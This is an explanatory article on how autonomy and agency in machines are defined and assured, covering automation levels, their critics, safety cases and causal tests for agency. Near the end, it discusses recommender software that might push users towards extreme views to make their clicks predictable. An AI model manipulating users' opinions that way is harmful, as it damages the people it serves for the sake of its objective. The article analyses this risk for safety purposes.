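# How autonomy and agency in technical systems are defined and assured

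## What automation, autonomy, agency and assurance mean

Autonomy and agency describe ways a machine can act without a person directing it. Engineers apply the terms to aircraft, cars, weapons, hospital equipment and software, while lawyers, philosophers and sociologists often use them for other properties. An engineer who calls a car autonomous usually means that it drives without anyone stepping in, but a philosopher may take this to mean that the car governs itself, which almost nobody believes. Assurance means using argument and evidence to justify confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety. It depends on how these terms are defined, because nobody can show that an autonomous machine is safe without first saying what it does alone and in which conditions.

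A room thermostat and an imaginary postal drone illustrate the differences. The thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature falls below a setting and off again when it rises. The drone carries post from a harbour to an island. Its operator enters the destination, and its software chooses the route, allowing for wind and no-fly areas.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is the use of a machine to perform a function that a person could otherwise perform. A pocket calculator, for example, automates long division. In engineering, autonomy is the extent to which a system carries out a stated task in stated conditions without human intervention. The calculator has almost no autonomy, because a person must press every key. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a workshop series for academia, industry and government, similarly describes autonomy as a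 capability that lets systems behave without direct control by a human operator. Engineers have proposed various numbered scales for degrees of autonomy.

Other definitions depend on how a machine gets from input to action. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), an essay from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, Thomas Christian Bächle distinguishes three kinds of machine. An automatic system reacts to a threshold value. An automated one follows detailed rules written in advance by its makers. An autonomous one finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations that nobody specified step by step, which makes machine learning part of the definition. *Frontiers of Autonomous Systems* (Omicini, 2018) quotes a different version from a US defence roadmap for unmanned systems. In the roadmap, an automatic system can follow a path it is given and correct for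 small disturbances, but it cannot work out the path from a goal. An autonomous system chooses its own behaviour to reach a goal that people have set, and it does not have to learn.

If the post drone's route planner is an ordinary search algorithm with no learning, the drone is autonomous by the roadmap's definition but only automated by Bächle's. The thermostat is automatic by both definitions. But if autonomy means freedom from intervention, the thermostat is highly autonomous at its one small task, since it may run for ten winters without anybody touching it. These disagreements are mostly about words, but they affect safety when a manufacturer uses "autonomous" in one sense and a buyer relies on it in another.

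### Self-government

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos*, self, and *nomos*, law. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral autonomy, an idea that philosophers usually credit to Kant, means using one's own reasoning to set the moral rules one follows, instead of simply doing what other people command. Personal autonomy is the capacity to decide for oneself how to live and to act on that decision, often regardless of whether the choice involves morality. Political autonomy is having one's decisions respected within a political setting.

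None of these is a higher degree of the engineering property. Someone who cannot dress or eat without a carer, but who thinks over a medical operation and refuses it, governs herself in the philosophical sense even though she needs help all day. The drone could fly unattended for a year and still not govern itself in that sense, because it never considers whether it should carry the post and other people set every rule it follows.

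Bächle thinks arguing over whether machines are really autonomous is unproductive, because the two sides start from such different premises that the answers are predictable: machines are not autonomous in the human sense, and it is questionable whether humans are either. This seems right for assurance, since assessors can find out whether a drone keeps away from a school without a theory of free will. But people tend to return to the philosophical sense when they assign blame. They ordinarily hold those who govern themselves responsible, so a company that calls its drone autonomous, meaning only that no pilot is watching, can leave the impression that responsibility has passed to the drone as well, which the engineering definition does not support.

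### Autonomous about what, and with respect to whom

Even in the engineering sense, "the drone is autonomous" is an incomplete statement. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, argued in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) that autonomy is a relational concept. In *From Automaticity to Autonomy* (2003), he and his colleague Rino Falcone gave the full statement as "x is autonomous about μ with respect to y", where x is the system, μ is the goal or matter in question, and y is the other party. Their *Founding Autonomy* (2004) adds that an agent is dependent on its environment or on other agents if it is not autonomous from them for a given goal and a resource that the goal needs.

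Filling in the blanks for the drone gives several answers at once.

| Matter (μ) | Other party (y) | Is the drone autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| The route | The operator | Yes, its software chooses |
| The destination | The operator | No, the operator types it in |
| Its own position | The satellite navigation service | No, it needs the signal |
| A charged battery | The ground crew | No, someone swaps the battery after each trip |

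The route and the destination concern self-direction, or freedom from outside control. The signal and the battery concern self-sufficiency, or a thing's ability to look after itself. HIIG's essay takes both meanings from Bradshaw and colleagues, who consider the term "autonomous system" strictly speaking a misnomer, since nothing is wholly self-sufficient or self-directed.

A system has executive autonomy if it can choose how to pursue a goal, and goal autonomy if it can choose the goal itself. A drone that chooses its route but not its destination has only executive autonomy. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) uses "executive" more narrowly, for an agent that may decide only how to execute a plan that someone else has completely specified. In that paper, an agent that finds its own plan for a delegated goal has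 "planning autonomy", and this category would include the drone.

The 1999 paper is more useful for its account of where a machine's autonomy comes from. In closed delegation, the client gives the agent a complete specification, such as fourteen waypoints with a height and speed for each. In open delegation, the client asks only for a result, such as a bag of post delivered to the island pier, and the agent has to work out how to achieve it. Autonomy grows as the specification becomes less detailed and the client passes on more decisions. It also grows when the client stops checking whether the job succeeded, or leaves the checking to the agent. For the same flight, a drone has more autonomy if its operator goes home than if the operator follows it on a map.

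People often delegate openly because they have no choice. The operator cannot know in the morning what the wind over the water will be at noon, but the drone will be able to detect it then. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the more likely its solution is to differ from the one the client expected. This can happen even if the agent has no goals of its own. In what they call critical help, the agent achieves the requested result by changing the plan. A drone does this when it detects an obstruction on the pier and sets the bag down on the beach next to it. The operator will probably welcome the change unless the beach was full of swimmers.

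### Agents, thermostats and light switches

Agency is the capacity to act towards an end, and computer scientists have found its lower limit hard to fix. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey that set much of the field's vocabulary, repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Their own "weak notion" of an agent is a computer system with four properties:

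- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does more than respond.

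A stronger notion of agency adds concepts that people normally apply to each other, such as belief, intention and obligation. The worry is that people can describe anything this way. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the AI researcher Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is coherently described as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. The description adds nothing, because everyone understands the switch well enough without it. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore propose that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs concepts such as belief and desire. This definition excludes the switch, but it makes agency depend partly on how much the observer knows. An engineer with the wiring diagram and a customer without it could disagree about whether the same machine is an agent, which is one reason to look for a formal test.

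In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) set out to distinguish autonomous agents from ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", in a way that affects what it senses later. A designer may have built in the agenda. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A thermostat qualifies because it warms the room and then senses the warmer room. Franklin and Graesser accept this result, remarking that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They also define agency relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

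Two years later, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) took the opposite view in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, though both sides agree on how a thermostat works. They class thermostats and the control systems of nuclear reactors as situated and autonomous, but not as agents, because these systems lack flexibility. By flexibility they mean responding to change in good time, taking the initiative where appropriate, and interacting with others.

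On that second verdict, the thermostat has autonomy without agency. The drone can come close to the reverse. If it still replans its route to the same pier in bad weather, but now hovers before each leg until the operator approves, it has much more capacity to act towards an end than any thermostat, and much less autonomy. Wooldridge and Jennings could not easily describe it this way, because they list autonomy among the properties that make something an agent, so anything that reduces autonomy also reduces agency. The distinction is useful in practice because the approval step lowers the drone's autonomy without making its planner less capable. If the operator gets into the habit of pressing "approve" without looking, the drone is again choosing its own route, regardless of what the procedure manual requires.

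### A small safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It begins with hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to harm in some conditions. For the drone, one hazard is being above the island's school, because if a motor fails there, the drone may fall on a child.

Suppose the company that runs the drone makes this claim: on the harbour route, in winds of up to ten metres per second, the drone does not fly over the school. Its argument is that the drone could end up there in two ways, by planning a route across the grounds or by drifting off a good route in the wind, and that the company has dealt with both. For the planner, the evidence is an analysis of the software, which keeps every route at least 50 metres from the school boundary. For the wind, the evidence is 200 test flights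 at speeds up to the limit, in which the drone never strayed more than 12 metres from its route. (The figures are invented, but the form is the usual one, and a full case repeats it for every hazard.)

The claim could be false even if all of that evidence were true. If the navigation signal were wrong by 80 metres, the drone would cross the playground while its navigation system showed it exactly on course. Much of the reason for writing the argument down is that a reviewer can then ask why it lists only two ways, a question with no obvious place in a review of the test results alone.

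The evidence can come from several kinds of work, including verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification is right for the system's use. If the specification marks the school grounds as forbidden, verification can show that the drone stays out of them. Validation might show that the specification should also cover the field next door, where the children play football.

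Testing means running the system, or part of it, on chosen cases and comparing what happens with what should happen. Its main limit is that ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests. If each flight has an independent chance *p* of crossing the school, the chance of 200 flights in a row without a crossing is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which is below 5% only when *p* is above about 1.5%. So 200 such flights rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1.5%. At ten flights a day, a rate of 1.5% would put the drone over the school roughly once a week. To rule out a rate of one crossing in a million flights by the same method, the company would need about three million flights without a crossing. The measured drift of 12 metres is more informative than the count of successes because it shows how much of the 50-metre margin the wind used up, though only for the winds on those days.

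Model checking, another way to address rare events, automatically searches all the states of a mathematical model for a violation of a stated property. A model of the route software might record the drone's mode, the state of the radio link and whether the next leg crosses the school. The checking program tries every combination the model can reach, including ones no tester thought of, such as the link dropping halfway through a change of route. It returns the steps leading to any violation it finds. If it finds none, the property holds for the model, but someone still has to argue that the model matches the drone.

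Runtime monitoring does part of the checking while the system is in use. For example, a separate program might compare the drone's position with the forbidden area every second during flight and trigger a landing if the drone gets too close. If the monitor reads the same navigation signal as the planner, it will have the same 80-metre error.

Topcu and colleagues give several reasons why formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include model checking, have had less effect on autonomous systems than on other engineered ones. Autonomous systems often work in surroundings that are partly unknown and change unpredictably. Components that learn may learn unsafe behaviour or grow too complicated to analyse. Handing control to a human operator at certain moments introduces new failures. They also see a significant bottleneck in the shortage of clear requirements that are precise enough to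 check a system against. These are workshop participants' judgements, not measurements, but they fit well with the account of open delegation, because people hand over the choice of means when they cannot foresee the circumstances, and a specification does not cover circumstances its writers did not foresee.

Topcu and colleagues add that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes the surroundings and the assumptions behind the reasoning. For the post drone, that context includes the wind limit of ten metres per second. The drone may still be safe in stronger winds, but the company's safety case doesn't cover them.

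### How the definition shapes the case

The context also includes people, and the choice of definition matters most here. If the company writes that the drone "flies autonomously" and means that no operator is supervising it, then the system to assure is the drone with its software. Nobody can correct a mistake during the flight, so the claim to prove is that the drone keeps away from the school by itself. The satellite service lies outside the system boundary, so its accuracy is an assumption in the assurance case, and someone has to justify it.

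If instead the operator watches a screen and can order a landing, the boundary must include the operator, the screen and the radio link. The claim is then about a person and a machine together, so it needs evidence about how quickly operators notice a wrong course, including on the fortieth uneventful flight. The 200 test flights provide that evidence only if someone measured the operators too. A company that leaves the y out of Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula can shift between the two claims, telling a regulator who asks about failures that an operator is watching, and an investor who asks about wages that the drone flies independently.

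## Numbered levels of automation and their critics

Engineers use numbered levels of automation to record which job a design leaves to the person, such as watching a drone on a screen or only typing in its destination. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and often an arm, which a person controls from a distance. Depth and danger limited what divers could do, and no robot of the time could do the work alone, so the levels described ways to get some of the benefit of such a robot with the machines available.

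### Ten levels and one valve

Suppose an undersea vehicle finds a leak in a pipeline, and closing the correct one of six valves will stop the leak. The ten levels divide the job between the operator and the vehicle's computer as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The operator works out which valves might stop the leak, picks one and drives the arm to close it |
| 2 | The computer lists all the valves that might work, and the operator picks |
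| 3 | The computer narrows the list to two |
| 4 | The computer suggests one valve |
| 5 | The computer suggests one valve and closes it if the operator approves |
| 6 | The computer picks a valve and closes it unless the operator objects within 30 seconds |
| 7 | The computer closes the valve, then informs the operator |
| 8 | The computer closes the valve and informs the operator only if asked |
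| 9 | The computer closes the valve and informs the operator only if its program finds a reason to |
| 10 | The computer decides everything and ignores the operator |

Up to level 4, nothing happens at the pipeline until the operator acts. If the operator does not respond, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the operator learns of the decision too late to prevent it, if at all, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards.

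Most people know the scale from a summary with one line per level, like this one. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table ran to three pages, with separate columns for the human's and the computer's functions and arrows showing which function led to which. The functions included requesting options, getting them, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and telling the other party about it. The table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing one valve. Later writers applied the levels to whole vehicles and missions, which contain thousands of such steps.

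### Four scores instead of one

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Dealing with a leak, for example, involves finding it before choosing a valve. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate each to a different degree.

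Here are invented scores for two undersea vehicles, with 0 for manual and 10 for automatic.

| Function | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 9: sensors sweep the pipeline unattended | 1: the operator steers a camera |
| Analysing it | 7: software locates the leak and flags doubtful readings | 3: software sharpens the picture, and the operator locates the leak |
| Deciding | 3: software offers two valves | 7: software picks a valve, and the operator has 30 seconds to object |
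| Acting | 1: the operator drives the arm | 9: the arm closes the valve unaided |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The averages make the two vehicles look alike. The 1978 scale separates them, at levels 3 and 6, but leaves out whether the software or the operator found the leak. With vehicle A, the main danger is that the software puts the leak in the wrong place and the operator, who has never seen the raw readings, believes it. With vehicle B, the operator may misread an unclear picture, and the arm acts on the mistake 30 seconds later. A safety case for A therefore needs evidence about the sensors and the analysis software, while one for B needs evidence about how well people read the pictures and use the 30 seconds before the arm acts.

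Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose each of the four scores mainly by its effect on the people using the system, because automation changes what people do and can give them new work coordinating with the machine. They did not treat the scores as a measure of progress. Johnson and colleagues think the revision is still flawed because it sorts the functions into types but ignores how the person and the machine depend on each other while carrying them out.

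### Calculating the autonomy of a coffee machine

Someone still has to assign levels by judgement. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, tried to calculate autonomy instead. They argue that independence from people cannot be the whole of it, because a washing machine is about as independent as a robot vacuum cleaner, yet people are more inclined to call the vacuum cleaner autonomous. The difference, in their view, is that the vacuum cleaner has a more complex task. Their formula combines the two properties:

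autonomy = *I* × (1 − e^(−*C*/λ))

*I* is independence, the share of a task's interactions that the system initiates. *C* is the task's complexity, roughly the number of ways to do it, and λ is a benchmark for the most complex task current technology can manage. A hammer scores zero because it makes no decisions. No machine can reach 100%, since that would require infinite complexity.

Their worked example is a machine that makes coffee from capsules. The user spends 35 seconds in total: 5 taking a capsule, 10 placing it, 15 taking a cup, 3 placing it, 1 switching the machine on and 1 choosing the strength. The machine heats, brews and dispenses for 15 seconds each. The method counts an interaction's time once for each thing it involves, so heating counts once (water), brewing three times (capsule, water and coffee) and dispensing twice (coffee and cup), which gives the machine a total of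 90. Its independence is therefore 90/125, or 72%. Beernaert and colleagues set λ at 1 and assigned a complexity of 0.5 to the machine's task and 1 to the user's, which makes the machine's autonomy 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 28.3%.

They then considered two redesigns. In one, the machine fetches its own capsule and cup. In the other, it recognises the user and chooses a suitable coffee, a change they represented by swapping the two complexity values.

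| Design | Machine's independence | Machine's autonomy | User's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 28.3% | 17.7% |
| Fetches capsule and cup | 98.2% | 38.6% | 1.1% |
| Chooses the coffee | 72% | 45.5% | 11.0% |
| Both | 98.2% | 62.1% | 0.7% |

Together, the changes add 33.8 percentage points, more than the 27.5 they add separately, because the formula multiplies independence by a term for complexity.

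The decimals give a false impression of precision. Beernaert and colleagues acknowledge that they assigned the complexity values subjectively, and those values account for much of the result. The independence figure also depends on duration. If the heater were worse and needed 30 seconds instead of 15, the machine's independence would rise to 75% and its autonomy to 29.5%, though it would do nothing new. The benchmark changes too, so doubling λ to reflect better technology elsewhere would cut the original machine's autonomy to 15.9% with no change to the machine itself. Beernaert and colleagues accept this consequence, and say that early washing machines were more autonomous in their day than the same machines would be now.

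For assurance, the bigger limitation is that the formula assumes the system performs satisfactorily, so the machine's score of 62.1% is no evidence that it won't scald someone. The paper notes that anyone can make a system highly autonomous by giving it vast freedom and cutting off outside input, although most systems would then work badly.

### The case against levels

By 2012 the US military was buying many machines described in terms of these scales, so it had reason to worry about them. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended against relying on levels. An article in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, attributes this recommendation to the fact that different authors' levels rarely agree. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) reports that the board defined autonomy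 as a capability that makes a particular action automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". This is still the engineering sense, since other people set the boundaries. The board proposed replacing levels with a framework that has three facets: who controls what at each rank, how that changes during a mission, and the trade-offs in moving work between people and machines.

The board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, to attack the assumptions behind the levels. A summary from the University of Colorado Boulder lists the seven myths, which are roughly these:

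1. Autonomy has a single dimension.
2. Levels of autonomy are clearly separate.
3. Autonomy is a "widget", a part that engineers can add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are fully autonomous.
5. A fully autonomous machine has no need to collaborate with people.
6. More autonomous machines simply replace people or multiply what they can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

Johnson and colleagues, including Bradshaw and Hoffman, had already given an example that counts against the first two. They imagine a machine at about level 6, a little over halfway up the scale, that can find options, select one and carry it out, but does each only when a person asks or approves. The machine is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do all of the task work itself, but it has no autonomy in the sense of freedom from outside control. Higher levels also don't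 always give the computer more power. At level 3, a computer that shows the operator only two of six valves has largely made the decision if the operator has no other way to learn about the remaining four.

The fourth myth depends on the size of the task. Some vehicles in the Urban Challenge, a driverless-car competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, could follow a road but couldn't deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the competition's task but fully autonomous at following an empty road. Johnson and colleagues conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. Like Castelfranchi and Falcone, they treat autonomy as relational, which also explains why nobody can install it like a part.

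Most of these objections apply to the short version of the scale and to the uses people made of it. The fuller 1978 table covered a single step and showed the human's part, but Johnson and colleagues found a gap in it too. At level 6 the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", yet the table contains no stop function. An engineer who built only the functions listed would give the operator a warning but no way to stop the computer.

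### The work left to the operator

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had earlier criticized the sixth myth, that machines simply replace people, in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She argued that a designer who tries to eliminate an unreliable operator still leaves that operator the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The remaining tasks are often the hardest, and automating the easy ones can make them even harder.

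Manual skill fades without use. An experienced process operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. After months of only monitoring, an experienced operator may control the plant like an inexperienced one when a fault calls for better control than usual. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

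Monitoring is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it decides better than a person, the person has no good basis for judging whether it has decided well. At level 6, the undersea operator has to both keep watch and judge the computer's decision, with 30 seconds to object after perhaps a year without seeing a leak.

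Bainbridge's remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that is unrealistic. For faults that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice.

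Her paper argues from earlier studies, mainly of process plants and flight decks. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested part of the idea in a simulated control task. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, as long as it kept working, but they recovered worse after a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018), in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, say that military buyers have been slow to learn this lesson. They describe a persistent belief that automation reduces staffing, training and errors, when in practice it gives operators extra monitoring work.

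### Designing for interdependence

Johnson and colleagues propose an approach called coactive design, which starts from the interdependence of person and machine. For each step of an activity, the designer asks what each party does and what it needs from the other. Before approving a computer's proposal to close a valve, for example, the operator needs to know the reasons for it and the computer's confidence level. The computer needs the operator's approval and information about any constraints, such as a diver working near one of the valves.

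Some of these needs are strict, such as approval, without which the valve cannot close. Others are "soft", such as a message that the arm is running late or that the current has changed. The job can go ahead without these messages, but Johnson and colleagues suspect that such support separates great teams from good ones.

Designers in this tradition often want each party to be observable, predictable and directable. The undersea vehicle is observable if the operator can see which valve it has gripped and what its sensors read. It is predictable if the operator can tell what it will do next, and directable if the operator can stop it or rule out valve four. All three could improve without changing the vehicle's level of automation. An assessor can also test them, for example by measuring how long an operator takes to notice that the arm is on the wrong valve, and by checking whether the stop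 command works after the arm has begun to turn it.

More collaboration between people and machines isn't always better. Bainbridge reports a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer's. In Endsley and Kaber's experiment, people and software generating options jointly did significantly worse than either working alone. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* supports coactive design with analysis and a hypothetical example. Results like these two are a reason to test each new link between person and machine.

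### What levels are still good for

Sheridan has answered some of the criticism. He remarked that people took the published levels more seriously than expected, and his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that the scale was a response to the popular view that a system was either automated or not. The original report did not offer the scale as guidance for design. Even if its steps are uneven, a scale can counter that either-or view by making people ask how much is automated and who approves.

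Regulators and buyers also need short descriptions that they can put in a rule. If a pipeline company requires human approval before any valve closes, it has ruled out level 6 and above, and an inspector can check that it complies. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, includes a table of levels from high to low. Carmakers use a separate set of driving levels published by the standards body SAE, and researchers have since proposed five levels for language-model agents. Coactive design produces a long table of dependencies for each activity, which is more useful to an engineer than to someone drafting a contract.

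Levels have been less successful at predicting how people will behave. Kaber himself later questioned the evidence. In their reply to him, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may not describe what operators do in complex systems and that their predictions often don't match real-life observations. The pipeline company's rule can guarantee that an operator presses a button before the valve closes, but the company would have to watch operators at work to find out whether they look at the readings first.

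## A causal test for whether a system is an agent

A level of automation describes how tasks are divided between people and machines, but not whether the machine's work counts as pursuing a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition leaves that partly to the observer's judgement. Other researchers, many at the AI company DeepMind, have since tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment.

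Most of them start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance means predicting what a thing will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts on them sensibly. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, in which people use the laws of physics to predict, for example, how a stone will fall. On his view, people may ascribe goals to anything as long as this helps them predict it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, give the example of a neural network that plays the board game go. A mechanical description would be a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

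### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the system might observe. An experiment could check whether a system meets this definition.

*Discovering Agents* contrasts a firm with a rock. The firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Both are optimal in their current conditions, so to tell which is an agent, an observer has to ask whether it would adapt if those conditions changed.

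Kenton and colleagues put this question in terms of causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables (features that can take different values), with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. To find the arrows, experimenters intervene, which means setting a variable themselves instead of waiting for it to change. A barometer usually falls before rain, but pushing its needle down doesn't make it rain, so there is no arrow from the needle to the rain.

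Each ordinary variable also has a mechanism variable. The ordinary variable records what happened on one occasion, such as a mouse slipping to the left. The mechanism variable records the rule behind such events, such as how slippery the ice is on every occasion. For a decision, the mechanism is the policy. A system therefore adapts its policy to the effects of its actions if an arrow runs from the mechanism of those effects to the mechanism of the action.

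### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

The paper's smallest example has a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it reaches the square it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Swapping the probabilities for the ice, the cheese or both gives the other rows of this table.

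| Mouse lands where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The procedure then goes as follows.

1. Find the arrows. The experimenter holds everything fixed except two variables, changes one and watches the other. Moving the cheese to the left changes the mouse's policy from right to left, and so does reversing the ice. Both mechanisms therefore have an arrow to the policy. There is no arrow back, because the ice doesn't get less slippery when the mouse changes its mind.
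2. Separate ends from means. The experimenter makes the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse lands. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Getting cheese has no further effects in the graph to cut off, so it counts as an end.
3. Check that the policy responds because of what the choice brings about. The experimenter makes the landing place independent of the mouse's choice. If the mouse now stops adapting to the location of the cheese, it had been choosing for the sake of the cheese.
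4. Label the variables. The direction is a decision, because its policy passed the check in step 3. Getting the cheese is the utility, meaning the thing the decision is for. The landing place is neither. A decision linked to a utility makes an agent.

The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change. An experimenter could run many trials with the new ice and record the mouse's policy once it has stopped learning. A single trial with the new ice would not show whether the mouse adapts, since even a perfectly rational mouse would not know about the change in advance.

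Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses the best available policy after every intervention. The proof therefore covers only ideal agents, and the procedure could miss a real mouse that ignores modest changes in the ice. Another assumption fails when two agents have the same utility. For example, if a robot assists a person and both have the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to fix, but a sociologist who believes in distributed agency might not.

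### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose an experimenter replaces the heater behind a thermostat with a unit that cools the room. A policy suited to the new unit would switch it on when the room is too warm. The finished thermostat still switches it on when the room is too cold, which makes the room colder, so the unit stays on. Because its policy has not responded to the change, the thermostat is not an agent by this definition. Franklin and Graesser counted it as an agent because they asked only whether its output affects what it senses later.

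Suppose the designers had known about the cooling unit before they built the thermostat. They would probably have wired the switch the other way round. In this version of the experiment the policy does respond, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The two conclusions differ because the designers can act between the change and the measurement only in this version.

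The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its policy according to a reward. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. However, including that process makes almost any manufactured object part of an agent, since even a hammer would have been made differently if nails behaved differently.

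Including it can still expose a mistake in a safety analysis. Earlier work considered the risk that software that recommends content might push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make their clicks easier to predict. It proposed rewarding the software for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. In an ordinary causal graph, this removed any incentive to change the user's opinions.

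Kenton and colleagues asked what would happen if people reacted differently to the recommendations. If engineers had built the user model from past clicks, as they commonly do, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different recommendation policy. The software would therefore adapt to how it changes people's opinions, which is evidence that it influences them in a goal-directed way. The original proposal was probably meant for another kind of user model, but its graph did not distinguish between the two. The analysis was theoretical, and nobody intervened on a real recommender to confirm it.

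### Judging from behaviour

Orseau and colleagues' earlier test needs no interventions. It compares two ways of describing what a system did. A device description gives a response to each situation, such as turning whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

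P(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the average probability of the observed behaviour under the agent descriptions, and *D* is the average under the device descriptions.

In one experiment, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent rather than a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions.

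In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It was rated almost certainly an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal, and more likely a device if they did not. So the probability depends on which descriptions the observer includes. Kenton and colleagues add that this kind of test may wrongly count the rock in the pipe as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. It also works poorly for very simple choices, since a goal can hardly shorten the description of a single left-or-right decision.

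MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single decision with *n* options, the score is:

*G* = max E[log *p*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *s* is what the system observed, *d* is what it did, and E is the average over occasions. *p* is the prediction for a system that pursues the goal with some degree of skill and is otherwise as random as possible. The maximum selects the degree of skill that gives the best predictions.

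A mouse that sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, because the best prediction of its behaviour has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options. One that always runs away from it gets the same score, because such consistency is equally unlikely to be an accident. A system that cannot affect the goal at all scores zero.

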